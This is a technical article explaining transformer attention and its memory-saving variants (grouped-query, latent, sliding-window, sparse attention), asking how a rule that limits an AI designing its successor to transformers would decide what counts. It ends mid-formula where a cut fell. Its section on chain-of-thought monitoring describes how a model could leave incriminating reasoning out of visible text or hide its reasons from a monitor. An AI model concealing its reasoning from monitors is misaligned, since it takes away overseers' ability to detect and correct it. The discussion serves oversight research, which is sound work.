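# From softmax attention to linear attention and state-space hybrids, and where a rule about transformers should stop applying

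## How a transformer's attention works, and what a rule about transformers has to decide

A transformer is a type of neural network for sequences, mainly text. It processes all positions of a text in parallel and moves information between them by an operation called attention. The architecture underlies nearly all of the most capable AI systems, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues noted in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Since the transformer was invented in 2017, engineers have altered attention in small steps, mostly to save memory and computation. Some recent language models use attention in only a minority of their layers, while the other layers keep a running memory of fixed size. These models still share most of their parts with the original transformer, so it is not obvious whether they count as transformers. The answer makes little difference for most purposes, but it matters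 for a rule that permits transformers and forbids everything else.

Before 2017 the usual network for text was recurrent. It read a sentence one word at a time and kept a vector (a list of numbers) $h_t$ that represented everything read so far, computing each $h_t$ from the one before. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so extra processors help little and training time grows with the length of the text, as the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and kept only attention, which translation systems had mostly used alongside a recurrent network. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, for English to German. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems, and the model took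 a fraction of the computation to train.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The original transformer, published in 2017, used an English–German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the original transformer adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum passes through a stack of layers.

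A layer has two parts. The first moves information between positions; the general name for it is the token mixer, and in a transformer the token mixer is attention. The second is the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

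In the 2017 model, the vectors had 512 numbers, and the feed-forward block widened them to 2,048 before narrowing them again. This block processes each position separately, so one token can affect another only through the token mixer. This is why changes to the token mixer make it hard to define a transformer.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

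Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. After the last layer, a token's vector therefore equals its embedding plus everything the layers have added. Researchers who study models' internals rely heavily on this because it lets them split a result into contributions from single components.

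After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. A long answer takes thousands of these runs. Training doesn't have to go one token at a time, because the whole text already exists and the model can predict every token from its predecessors in one parallel pass.

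### Softmax attention

For each token, attention computes three vectors from the residual stream by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of the current token and the keys of the available tokens together determine how much each of those tokens counts. The values are what then gets passed on. With $x_t$ for the vector of the token at position $t$, and $d$ for the number of entries in a query or key:

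$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp\!\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ is a score for token $i$. The softmax, the fraction on the right, exponentiates the scores to make them positive and divides each result by their total, so the weights $a_{t,i}$ sum to one. The output $o_t$ is the weighted average of the values.

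Suppose three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 4, its weight becomes about 0.94 and the other two tokens contribute little to the average. Softmax attention can therefore blend many tokens or nearly copy a single one, however far back it is in the text.

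Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With 128 entries and no division, scores would typically be about 11 above or below zero, and the softmax would give almost all the weight to one token. The researchers suspected that this stalls training, because small changes in the scores then barely change the output.

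The sums in the formula stop at $t$, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This makes the attention causal. In practice, the software sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Without this mask, the model could use the token it is being trained to predict.

One set of attention weights per token produces a single average, which blurs together information that may be in different places, such as the subject of a sentence and the tense of its verb. Vaswani and colleagues therefore used multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. They used eight heads, each with its own smaller matrices and with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same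 as each head independently adding its own result to the residual stream, so researchers can study heads one at a time.

### The KV cache and an example model

When the model generates text, each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, in every layer and head. These never change, because the mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones. So the software computes them once and keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. It discards old queries because they aren't needed again.

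Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache for one text as

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. "KV heads" are heads with keys and values of their own; in full multi-head attention that means all of them.

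An invented but realistic model makes the later changes to attention easy to compare. It has 64 layers, each with 64 heads of dimension 128, stores its numbers in 16 bits (2 bytes), and accepts 131,072 tokens of context, which is the length of a long book. Its residual stream is 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers wide. With full multi-head attention, each token takes up

$$2 \times 64 \times 64 \times 128 \times 2 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ MiB}$$

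and the full context takes

$$131{,}072 \times 2 \text{ MiB} = 262{,}144 \text{ MiB} = 256 \text{ GiB}$$

or about 275 billion bytes. An Nvidia H100, a common processor for AI, has 80 billion bytes of fast memory. The cache for a single text would fill more than three of them before the model's own weights had found any room.

Real models give figures of the same order. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model with 32 layers and 32 heads, needs a cache of about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens, according to *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025). *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache for Llama 3 70B at about 336 billion bytes for 128,000 tokens if every head kept its own keys and values. Meta designed the model's heads to share keys and values to avoid needing a cache that large.

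Besides storing the cache, the model has to read all of it again for every token it generates. At a single H100's bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, reading 256 GiB once would take about 82 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes much less time than the reading. Singh calculates that an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, while attention over a 16-bit cache needs only about one operation per byte. Users served together can share one reading of the model's weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which has to be read separately.

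A long prompt also takes a lot of computation, because attention compares all pairs of positions. For 131,072 tokens, that makes about 8.6 billion pairs under the causal mask. The example model has 4,096 heads across its layers, so it computes some 35 trillion scores before it produces its first word. Vaswani and colleagues knew about this growth and had a good reason to accept it. By their count, the work in an attention layer grows with $n^2 d$, for $n$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, while the work in a recurrent layer grows with $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes less work when $n$ is smaller than $d$, which in 2017 was usually true of single sentences. In the example model, $n$ is 16 times $d$, so by this count attention takes more work than recurrence. Much of the later interest in fixed-size memories comes from this reversal.

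### A rule about transformers

Consider the following rule:

> An AI system that designs its successor may use only transformer architectures.

The example is invented and doesn't come from the existing texts that use the word "transformer" or from the draft treaty on superintelligence. It is based on a situation where an AI system does much of the engineering for the next system, including choosing the architecture, and people must judge whether the result is safe using only the methods they have.

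*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It reports that researchers developed and tested those methods predominantly on transformer language models, and made many of the central techniques specifically for residual streams, feed-forward blocks and attention. An attention head's weights $a_{t,i}$, for example, show directly which earlier tokens it drew on. For models with a recurrent memory, the survey lists much more basic questions as open, such as how the memory stores information and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next. These questions are open mostly because they have been studied too little, and several techniques have already worked on recurrent models, with varying success. But someone who must approve a new system soon may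 not want to wait for more research.

A second reason concerns monitoring. Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can have another program read it for signs of bad intent. Korbak and colleagues argue that the transformer's structure makes this text informative. Within the model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention carries it to later tokens, but layer 10 at a later token receives what layer 9 produced at earlier tokens, never what layer 40 produced. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a written token. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, where a monitor may see it.

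Korbak and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees much. A model could still leave the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the text, and some harmful acts may need little reasoning. But they warn that new architectures could remove even this advantage, and suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with a design whose chain of thought nobody can monitor. They have in mind designs that carry out long reasoning in internal vectors. Their argument does not settle whether a more efficient token mixer has the same effect.

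The case against the rule is that it may block harmless changes and miss dangerous ones. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied looped models, which run ordinary transformer layers several times. On some tasks, more repetitions made the chain of thought less revealing when the model was instructed to conceal its reasons, but they found no evidence that looped models are less monitorable in general.

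Anyone applying the rule has to decide what counts as a transformer, and the original paper does not settle that. The 2017 network had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, while most language models now have only the decoder. Many have also changed the feed-forward block or the way attention stores its keys and values, but Barez and colleagues still treat these as variants of transformer components. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a public collection of diagrams, held 102 models on 5 September 2026, including several in which attention does only part of the mixing.

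A rule about transformers could decide which models it covers in at least four ways. A parts test counts a model as a transformer if it contains the components on a fixed list. A softmax-share test requires a minimum proportion of the model's token mixers to use softmax attention. A lineage test admits a model that descends from a transformer, for instance because its developers reused the weights of one or trained it to imitate one. A safety-evidence test admits a new model as long as the test results, interpretability findings and monitoring methods that people relied on for its predecessor still hold for it.

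## Sharing and compressing the stored keys and values

The example model's 256 GiB cache is so large because every head keeps its own keys and values. Three changes to attention reduce it. All heads can share one key and one value per token, each group of heads can share one of each, or the model can store a short vector and rebuild the keys and values from it. All three keep the softmax, so each head still gives every earlier token a weight.

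### One key and value for all heads

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed the most drastic version, multi-query attention. Each head $h$ keeps its own query matrix, but the layer has only one key matrix and one value matrix:

$$q_t^{(h)} = W_Q^{(h)} x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

The heads can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ. The cache shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads, from 256 GiB to 4 GiB in the example model.

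Shazeer tested the idea on a translation model with 211 million parameters, widening the feed-forward blocks to make up for the parameters lost by removing key and value matrices. The decoder's time per generated token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training speed hardly changed. Translation quality on the development set fell from 26.7 BLEU to 26.5. On a separate language-modelling test, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words.

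Shazeer also tried shrinking the cache by using fewer or smaller heads. Those models had perplexities of 30.9 to 31.2. Having many different queries therefore seems to matter more than having many different keys. But he measured speed on sequences of 128 tokens and trained the translation models on sequences of 256, so his results are weak evidence about long documents.

Researchers at Google trained several versions of T5-Large, an encoder-decoder model, from scratch with multi-query attention. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) reports that the training loss often spiked, and that the finished models diverged as soon as the researchers fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs.

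Multi-query attention also wastes memory when a model runs on several processors. Engineers usually split an attention layer by giving each processor some of the heads. Because all heads share the same keys and values, every processor has to hold a copy.

### One key and value per group

Ainslie and colleagues proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention. It divides the heads into $G$ groups, and the heads in each group share one key and one value per token. With as many groups as heads, this is ordinary multi-head attention, and with one group it is multi-query attention. With eight groups of eight heads, the example model needs 32 GiB to store its keys and values.

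On eight processors, each one can hold the keys and values of one group, which take up 4 GiB. Multi-query attention uses the same amount of memory per processor, because each one holds a copy of the same keys and values, but the model gets only one set instead of eight. Meta's Llama 3 70B uses the grouped arrangement, with 8 key-value heads for 64 query heads. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference*, it stores 4,096 bytes per token per layer, an eighth of what full multi-head attention would need. That reduces the 336 billion bytes mentioned earlier to about 42 billion.

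Developers do not have to train a grouped model from scratch. Ainslie and colleagues took T5-XXL, a larger model in the same family, and averaged the key matrices of the heads within each group, then did the same with the value matrices. They continued the original training for 5% of its original number of steps, which took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 processors. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on five summarization datasets, one translation dataset and one question-answering dataset:

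| Model | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| T5-XXL, multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5-XXL, converted to 8 groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| T5-XXL, converted to multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5-Large, multi-head | 46.0 | 0.37 |

The grouped model kept nearly all the quality, ran more than five times as fast, and was faster than even the much smaller T5-Large. It also performed reasonably well after the averaging alone, while the multi-query model needed further training to be useful. This makes sense, since averaging all the heads destroys more of what they had learned than averaging a few.

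Ainslie and colleagues acknowledged that the standard score for summaries, which counts overlapping words, is a flawed measure of quality. They also noted that they had no grouped model trained from scratch to compare with and had tested only encoder-decoder models. Developers of decoder-only models adopted the method anyway. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

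### A compressed vector instead of keys and values

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced latent attention in its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024 and kept it in DeepSeek-V3. As DeepSeek (2024) describes it in the technical report on V3, the layer first multiplies each token's vector by a matrix that makes it much shorter. This step is the down-projection. The result is the latent vector $c_t$, which in DeepSeek-V3 has 512 numbers. Each head has two further matrices that rebuild its key and its value from this vector:

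$$c_t = W_D\, x_t, \qquad k_t^{(h)} = W_{UK}^{(h)}\, c_t, \qquad v_t^{(h)} = W_{UV}^{(h)}\, c_t$$

The cache holds $c_t$ in place of the keys and values. In the example model, 512 numbers would replace 16,384 for each token in each layer. This restricts the model, because all the information the 64 heads get about a token has to fit in those 512 numbers. But training adjusts the compression along with the rest of the model, so the model can learn which information to keep.

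Rebuilding the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new token would be very expensive. A rearrangement avoids it. The score is a dot product, and the matrix can move from one side to the other:

$$q^{\top}\left(W_{UK}\, c_i\right) = \left(W_{UK}^{\top}\, q\right)^{\top} c_i$$

The software can thus transform the one current query instead of 131,072 stored vectors. Since the query is itself the product of a matrix and $x_t$, engineers can multiply the two matrices together in advance, and the rebuilding matrix is then absorbed into the query matrix. The values work similarly. A weighted average of rebuilt values equals the rebuilt average of the latent vectors:

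$$\sum_i a_i\, W_{UV}\, c_i = W_{UV} \sum_i a_i\, c_i$$

The layer never builds the full keys and values in memory. It averages the latent vectors before applying the value matrix, so that matrix can merge with the output matrix that follows.

In this form, all heads read the same stored vector, which serves as both key and value. *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) points out that this amounts to multi-query attention with wider heads. The wider heads require more arithmetic, but the processor has spare capacity for it during generation. By the formula in *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026), the example model would perform about 121 operations for each byte it reads from the cache, still well under the H100's limit of about 295.

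### Why positions need a separate part

The rearrangement fails with the most common way of encoding positions. Instead of adding a position vector to the embedding, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and many other models use rotary position embedding, which takes the entries of each query and key in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score between tokens $t$ and $i$ is

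$$\left(R_t\, q\right)^{\top}\left(R_i\, k\right) = q^{\top} R_{i-t}\, k$$

By design, the rotation makes the score depend on the distance between tokens rather than their positions in the text. With the rebuilt key $W_{UK}\, c_i$, the score becomes $q^{\top} R_{i-t}\, W_{UK}\, c_i$. The rotation sits between the query and the rebuilding matrix and differs for every distance, so no single matrix can absorb both. The software would have to transform the query again for every distance or go back to rebuilding keys.

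DeepSeek's solution was to keep position out of the compressed part. The layer computes a second, small key of 64 numbers directly from $x_t$, rotates it, and stores it next to the latent vector. All heads share this small key, and each head has 64 extra query numbers to match it. The score is the sum of an unrotated and a rotated dot product:

$$\frac{q^{C} \cdot k^{C} + q^{R} \cdot k^{R}}{\sqrt{128 + 64}}$$

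Only the unrotated part, marked $C$, is compressed. The cache therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 1,152 bytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, so full multi-head attention would store 65,536 bytes, about 57 times as much. A model can also omit rotary positions. Kimi K3's latent layers have none, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide by the developers of SGLang, which is software for running models.

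The table below compares the four designs for the example model. The last column gives the time a single H100 would take to read the whole cache once, if the cache fit in its memory.

| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Full context | Per processor, heads split over eight | One reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-head | 16,384 | 256 GiB | 32 GiB | 82 ms |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 32 GiB | 4 GiB | 10 ms |
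| Latent, 512 + 64 | 576 | 9 GiB | 9 GiB | 2.9 ms |
| Multi-query | 256 | 4 GiB | 4 GiB | 1.3 ms |

Latent attention has the same weakness as multi-query attention when its heads are split across several processors. Every head uses the whole latent vector, so each processor must store a full copy. With eight processors, latent attention takes up more memory on each one than grouped-query attention does. Engineers can instead assign different conversations to different processors, but Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) note in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* that some processors then sit idle while others finish a long text. They propose two or more smaller latent vectors, each used by some of the heads.

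### How much quality the savings cost

Published models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them reveals little about attention. Zadouri and colleagues trained the variants themselves, at four sizes, on the same collection of educational web text. The smallest models saw 25 billion tokens and the others 50 billion. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better:

| Design | 183M parameters | 433M | 876M | 1.47B |
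|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-head | 16.72 | 12.98 | 11.50 | 10.31 |
| Grouped-query, 4 key-value heads | 16.58 | 12.92 | 11.34 | 10.20 |
| Multi-query | 16.97 | 13.07 | 11.41 | not reported |
| Latent | 16.32 | 12.56 | 11.36 | 10.26 |

Full multi-head attention, which stores the most, was not the best at any size. Latent attention was clearly best at the two smaller sizes and about level with grouped-query attention at the two larger ones. Multi-query attention was worst at the two smaller sizes but did better than multi-head attention at 876 million parameters. At 1.47 billion, the best and worst of the three designs were only about 1% apart.

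Their benchmark results are harder to interpret. At 1.47 billion parameters, multi-head and grouped-query attention averaged 60.1% and 60.2% over seven tests, and latent attention averaged 59.1%. At 876 million, enlarging the rotary part of latent attention from 32 to 48 numbers raised its average from 56.7% to 57.8%, so a single setting made as much difference as the choice of design. At the two middle sizes, all the models scored about 25% on MMLU, one of the seven tests, which is what guessing would give on its four-option questions.

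In 2026, Meng and Pan made a narrower comparison between latent attention and a version in which eight heads share the same rebuilding matrices. They trained both at six model sizes with matched data. The restricted version ended with a slightly higher training loss, but the gap shrank from 0.0184 for the smallest model to 0.0041, or about 0.4% in perplexity, for the largest. Training loss doesn't measure how well the models handle new text.

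At these sizes, storing a quarter of the keys and values, or less, causes little or no loss that the tests can detect. This is less certain for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 300 times as many as Zadouri and colleagues used for the largest models in their comparison.

Developers of large models have not settled on one design. On 12 February 2026, MiniMax released M2.5, which has plain grouped-query attention, and z.AI released GLM-5, which adopted latent attention. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes both, along with Ant Group's Ling 2.5, which combines latent attention with a form of linear attention. PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, used the older multi-query attention.

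Researchers also keep adding variants. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) lists designs that use fewer but larger key-value heads, build keys and values from products of smaller pieces, or give each group of heads its own latent vector. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) proposes reconstructing the keys on demand. A rule that listed the permitted variants by name would need frequent revision.

### Which designs contain which

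Grouped-query attention is a special case of multi-head attention. If all heads in each group of a multi-head layer have identical key matrices and identical value matrices, the layer computes exactly what a grouped-query layer computes. Storing the shared keys and values once per group instead of once per head reduces memory use without changing the output. Multi-query attention adds the requirement that all groups use the same key and value matrices.

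Latent attention is also a restricted form of multi-head attention. If we ignore rotary positions, the key that head $h$ rebuilds for token $t$ is $W_{UK}^{(h)} W_D\, x_t$, and the product of the two matrices is an ordinary key matrix. Any latent layer is therefore a multi-head layer in which all heads compute their keys and values from the same narrow vector.

Meng and colleagues proved that latent attention can reproduce any grouped-query layer with a cache of the same size, but grouped-query attention cannot reproduce every latent-attention layer with the same cache size. Their construction copies the shared key matrix once for every head that uses it. The resulting matrix contains repeated blocks, so it factors exactly into a matrix that compresses and a matrix that expands. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. The compressed keys have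 4 × 128 = 512 numbers, and so do the compressed values, so the cache is the same size as the grouped model's.

The reverse fails because the expanding matrix does not have to contain repeated blocks. In the grouped model, each group of seven heads shares the same 128 key numbers. After the rewriting, further training can let each of the 28 heads combine all 512 numbers in its own way.

The proof depends on conditions that real models do not meet. It leaves out rotary positions and gives keys and values separate latent vectors, while DeepSeek uses one for both. Most importantly, it requires the latent vectors to be as wide as the grouped keys and values they replace, which is 2,048 numbers per token and layer in the example model with eight groups. A latent layer with 576 numbers can't reproduce every such grouped layer, nor can a grouped layer reproduce every such latent layer.

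In Meng and Pan's conversions, a narrower vector reduced accuracy. Converting Llama 3 8B from grouped-query attention to their form of latent attention cut the cache to 28% of its original size. Without further training, the model's average on eight tests fell from 69.0% to 56.9%. Qwen2.5-7B kept 56% of its cache, and its average fell only from 70.4% to 67.2%. After 30 billion tokens of additional training and a short fine-tuning, Llama's average was back at 69.0%, but its MMLU score was still 57.6%, compared with 62.1% before the conversion.

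They also converted in the other direction, forcing the 128 heads of DeepSeek-V3.1 to share rebuilding matrices in eight groups. The average on the eight tests barely changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%, but perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 3.21 to 6.05, a decline in performance that the average did not reflect.

For a rule about transformers, the direction of containment matters. If the rule permits whatever a multi-head layer can compute, it also permits the grouped, multi-query and latent forms, since each only adds restrictions. If it permits grouped-query attention, it covers multi-query attention but not latent attention, which can do things that a grouped layer cannot. (Whether a fixed list of parts would admit these variants is a separate matter, though DeepSeek describes V3 as still within the transformer framework.)

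Containment also describes only what a layer could compute, and two equivalent layers may learn different things in training. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models before and after the rewriting, and the rewritten models did better, particularly in mathematics and code. Because the rewriting had added some parameters, they also tested a version that was the same size as the rewritten model and started out equivalent to the original, but used a simpler factorization. It scored 82.11% on a test of school mathematics, against 81.96% for the original, so the extra parameters alone made almost no difference. The researchers could not yet explain why the factorization mattered.

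A rule that names one variant also has the problem that a single set of weights can run as two. In Meng and Pan's design, the software can rebuild keys and values for each group and run grouped-query attention, or absorb the matrices and run the multi-query form on the latent vector. In exact arithmetic the outputs are identical. On one Nvidia H800, the absorbed form was 3.5 times as fast. When they simulated one processor's share of a model split over eight, the grouped form was 1.8 times as fast. An operator could therefore switch forms to suit the hardware, and a rule that permitted only grouped-query attention would then forbid the same model it had permitted before.

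## Sliding-window and sparse attention

Sharing and compressing keys and values reduces the memory each token needs, but the cache still grows with every token. With eight key-value groups, the example model needs 32 GiB for 131,072 tokens and would need 64 GiB for twice as many. Two other changes reduce the number of tokens a layer processes. Sliding-window attention deletes the keys and values of old tokens, so the cache stops growing, but later queries can't use the deleted tokens. Learned sparse attention usually keeps every token and selects a few for each query. The cache keeps growing, but later queries can still select tokens that earlier ones skipped.

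### How a window works

With a window of $W$ tokens, the sums in the attention formula start at $t-W+1$ instead of 1:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=\max(1,\,t-W+1)}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

The weights still come from a softmax, but only over the tokens in the window. Suppose $W$ is 4. The first four tokens fill the cache. When the fifth arrives, the software stores its key and value and deletes the first token's. The fifth token then attends to tokens 2 to 5.

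*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) credits sliding-window attention to Longformer, a 2020 model for long documents. Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, used it in every layer.

In the example model with eight key-value heads, each token takes up 4,096 bytes per layer. A layer with a window of 4,096 tokens therefore stores at most 16 MiB, while a layer with full attention stores 512 MiB for the whole context.

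### How far information travels through the layers

A token outside the window can still affect the output. The first layer mixes information from the last $W$ tokens into each position. The second layer reads these mixed vectors, the oldest of which already contains information from a further $W-1$ tokens back. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the greatest possible reach after $L$ layers as

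$$R_L = L\,(W-1)$$

If all 64 layers of the example model had a window of 4,096, its maximum reach would be 64 × 4,095 = 262,080 tokens, about twice its context. In practice, reach grows much more slowly with depth and favours recent tokens, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026).

DeLise and Cromelin tested how much a model can still recall of text that has left its cache. They gave five models a text with a secret code near the start, limited the cache to 512 tokens, and let filler push the code out. The model then had to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. Just after the code's own keys and values had left the cache, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 32%, Qwen2.5 3B 47%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 100%. The keys and values of later tokens evidently contained information about the code, because those tokens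 had been processed while the code was still in the cache. When they recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, the models did no better than chance.

The effect weakens with distance. In the hardest version, at least 512 tokens of filler separated the code from the instruction that identified it, and the code had also left the cache. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 7B 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance. Only the two better models were designed with sliding windows, which suggests that models can learn to pass information along. But DeLise and Cromelin point out that the models differ in many other ways, and a choice among four codes is a poor measure of how much of a real conversation would survive.

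DeepSeek has evidence that this relay may not matter much when a model can access old tokens another way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a window in every layer, and most layers can also access a compressed record of the whole text. Restoring a deleted window cache exactly requires reprocessing the last $L \times W$ tokens, but DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that reprocessing only the last $W$ caused a negligible loss.

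### Why the first tokens matter

Deleting the oldest tokens ruins many models that were trained with full attention. These models give the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, a large share of their attention, even when those tokens carry no particular meaning. One explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Another, which *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* attributes to Barbero and colleagues, is that sinks keep repeated mixing from blurring the tokens together.

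Once the window has moved past the attention sinks, the attention weight they used to absorb goes to other tokens, and the output degrades badly. StreamingLLM (2023) avoids this without retraining by permanently keeping the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones.

Developers can also build the sink into the softmax. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned number $z'$ for each head to the denominator:

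$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{t,j}) + \exp(z')}$$

In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting $z'$ to 3 lowers the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.64 goes to no token. The formula is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose value is zero, so it changes little of substance. But a rule that defined softmax attention by weights that sum to one would, read literally, exclude it.

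A third remedy is a gate that scales the output of attention. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites experiments in which gating reduced the attention paid to the first token from 47% to under 5%. Arcee AI's Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, uses such a gate.

### Why models keep some global layers

With the sinks in place, a short window does surprisingly little damage on many standard tests. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues took eleven trained models and limited each to 64 tokens, four of them sinks, without any further training. The models kept on average 99.0% of their original score across six tests, and 93.2% on MMLU. (For one model, QwQ-32B, the published scores with and without the window are identical on all six tests. This may be an error that raised the averages slightly.)

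These tests require short answers, and models did much worse on longer tasks. On a test of school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6% to zero with a 64-token window and scored only 41.7% with a 512-token window. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also hid an item in filler text and asked Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve it. With a 256-token window, it succeeded 91.8% of the time in texts of about 500 tokens but 14.6% of the time in texts of about 4,000.

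Most developers who use windows therefore interleave windowed layers with global layers, which have full attention. The windowed layers handle nearby text efficiently, and the global layers can retrieve information from anywhere in the context. Raschka gives the arrangements for Olmo 3 and Trinity Large, and *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives the one for Gemma 4 31B, which has 50 windowed layers and 10 global ones.

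| Model | Windowed layers per global layer | Window in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 1,024 |
| Muse Glimmer | 3 | 2,048 |
| Olmo 3 | 3 | 4,096 |
| Trinity Large | 3 | 4,096 |

Google tested the ratio of windowed to global layers before choosing it, and according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), perplexity hardly changed even at seven to one. In a model with 2 billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens, the cache added 60% to memory use when every layer was global, and less than 15% when most layers had windows of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity is a weak test of long-range recall, though, because it averages over all tokens, and most of them can be predicted from nearby text. A model could therefore lose much of that recall with little effect on the average.

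The example model can follow the same pattern as Olmo 3 and Trinity Large. Let 48 of its 64 layers have a window of 4,096 tokens and 16 remain global, all with eight key-value heads. For the full context, the cache is

$$\underbrace{48 \times 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \text{ bytes}}_{0.75 \text{ GiB}} + \underbrace{16 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \text{ bytes}}_{8 \text{ GiB}} = 8.75 \text{ GiB}$$

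compared with 32 GiB when all layers are global. Three quarters of the layers now account for less than a tenth of the memory. The total still has no upper limit, because the 16 global layers keep everything. At 1,048,576 tokens, they would need 64 GiB and the windowed layers still only 0.75.

### Selecting tokens instead of discarding them

Even when the cache fits in memory, reading it takes time. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical estimates that attention takes 70–80% of the time needed to generate a token with 64,000 tokens of context. Most of the tokens in the context receive very little weight, so a layer that could find the important ones in advance might skip the rest.

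DeepSeek Sparse Attention finds them with a small extra module called the indexer, as DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The indexer has its own short queries and keys and gives each earlier token $s$ a score:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max\!\left(0,\; q^{I}_{t,j}\cdot k^{I}_{s}\right)$$

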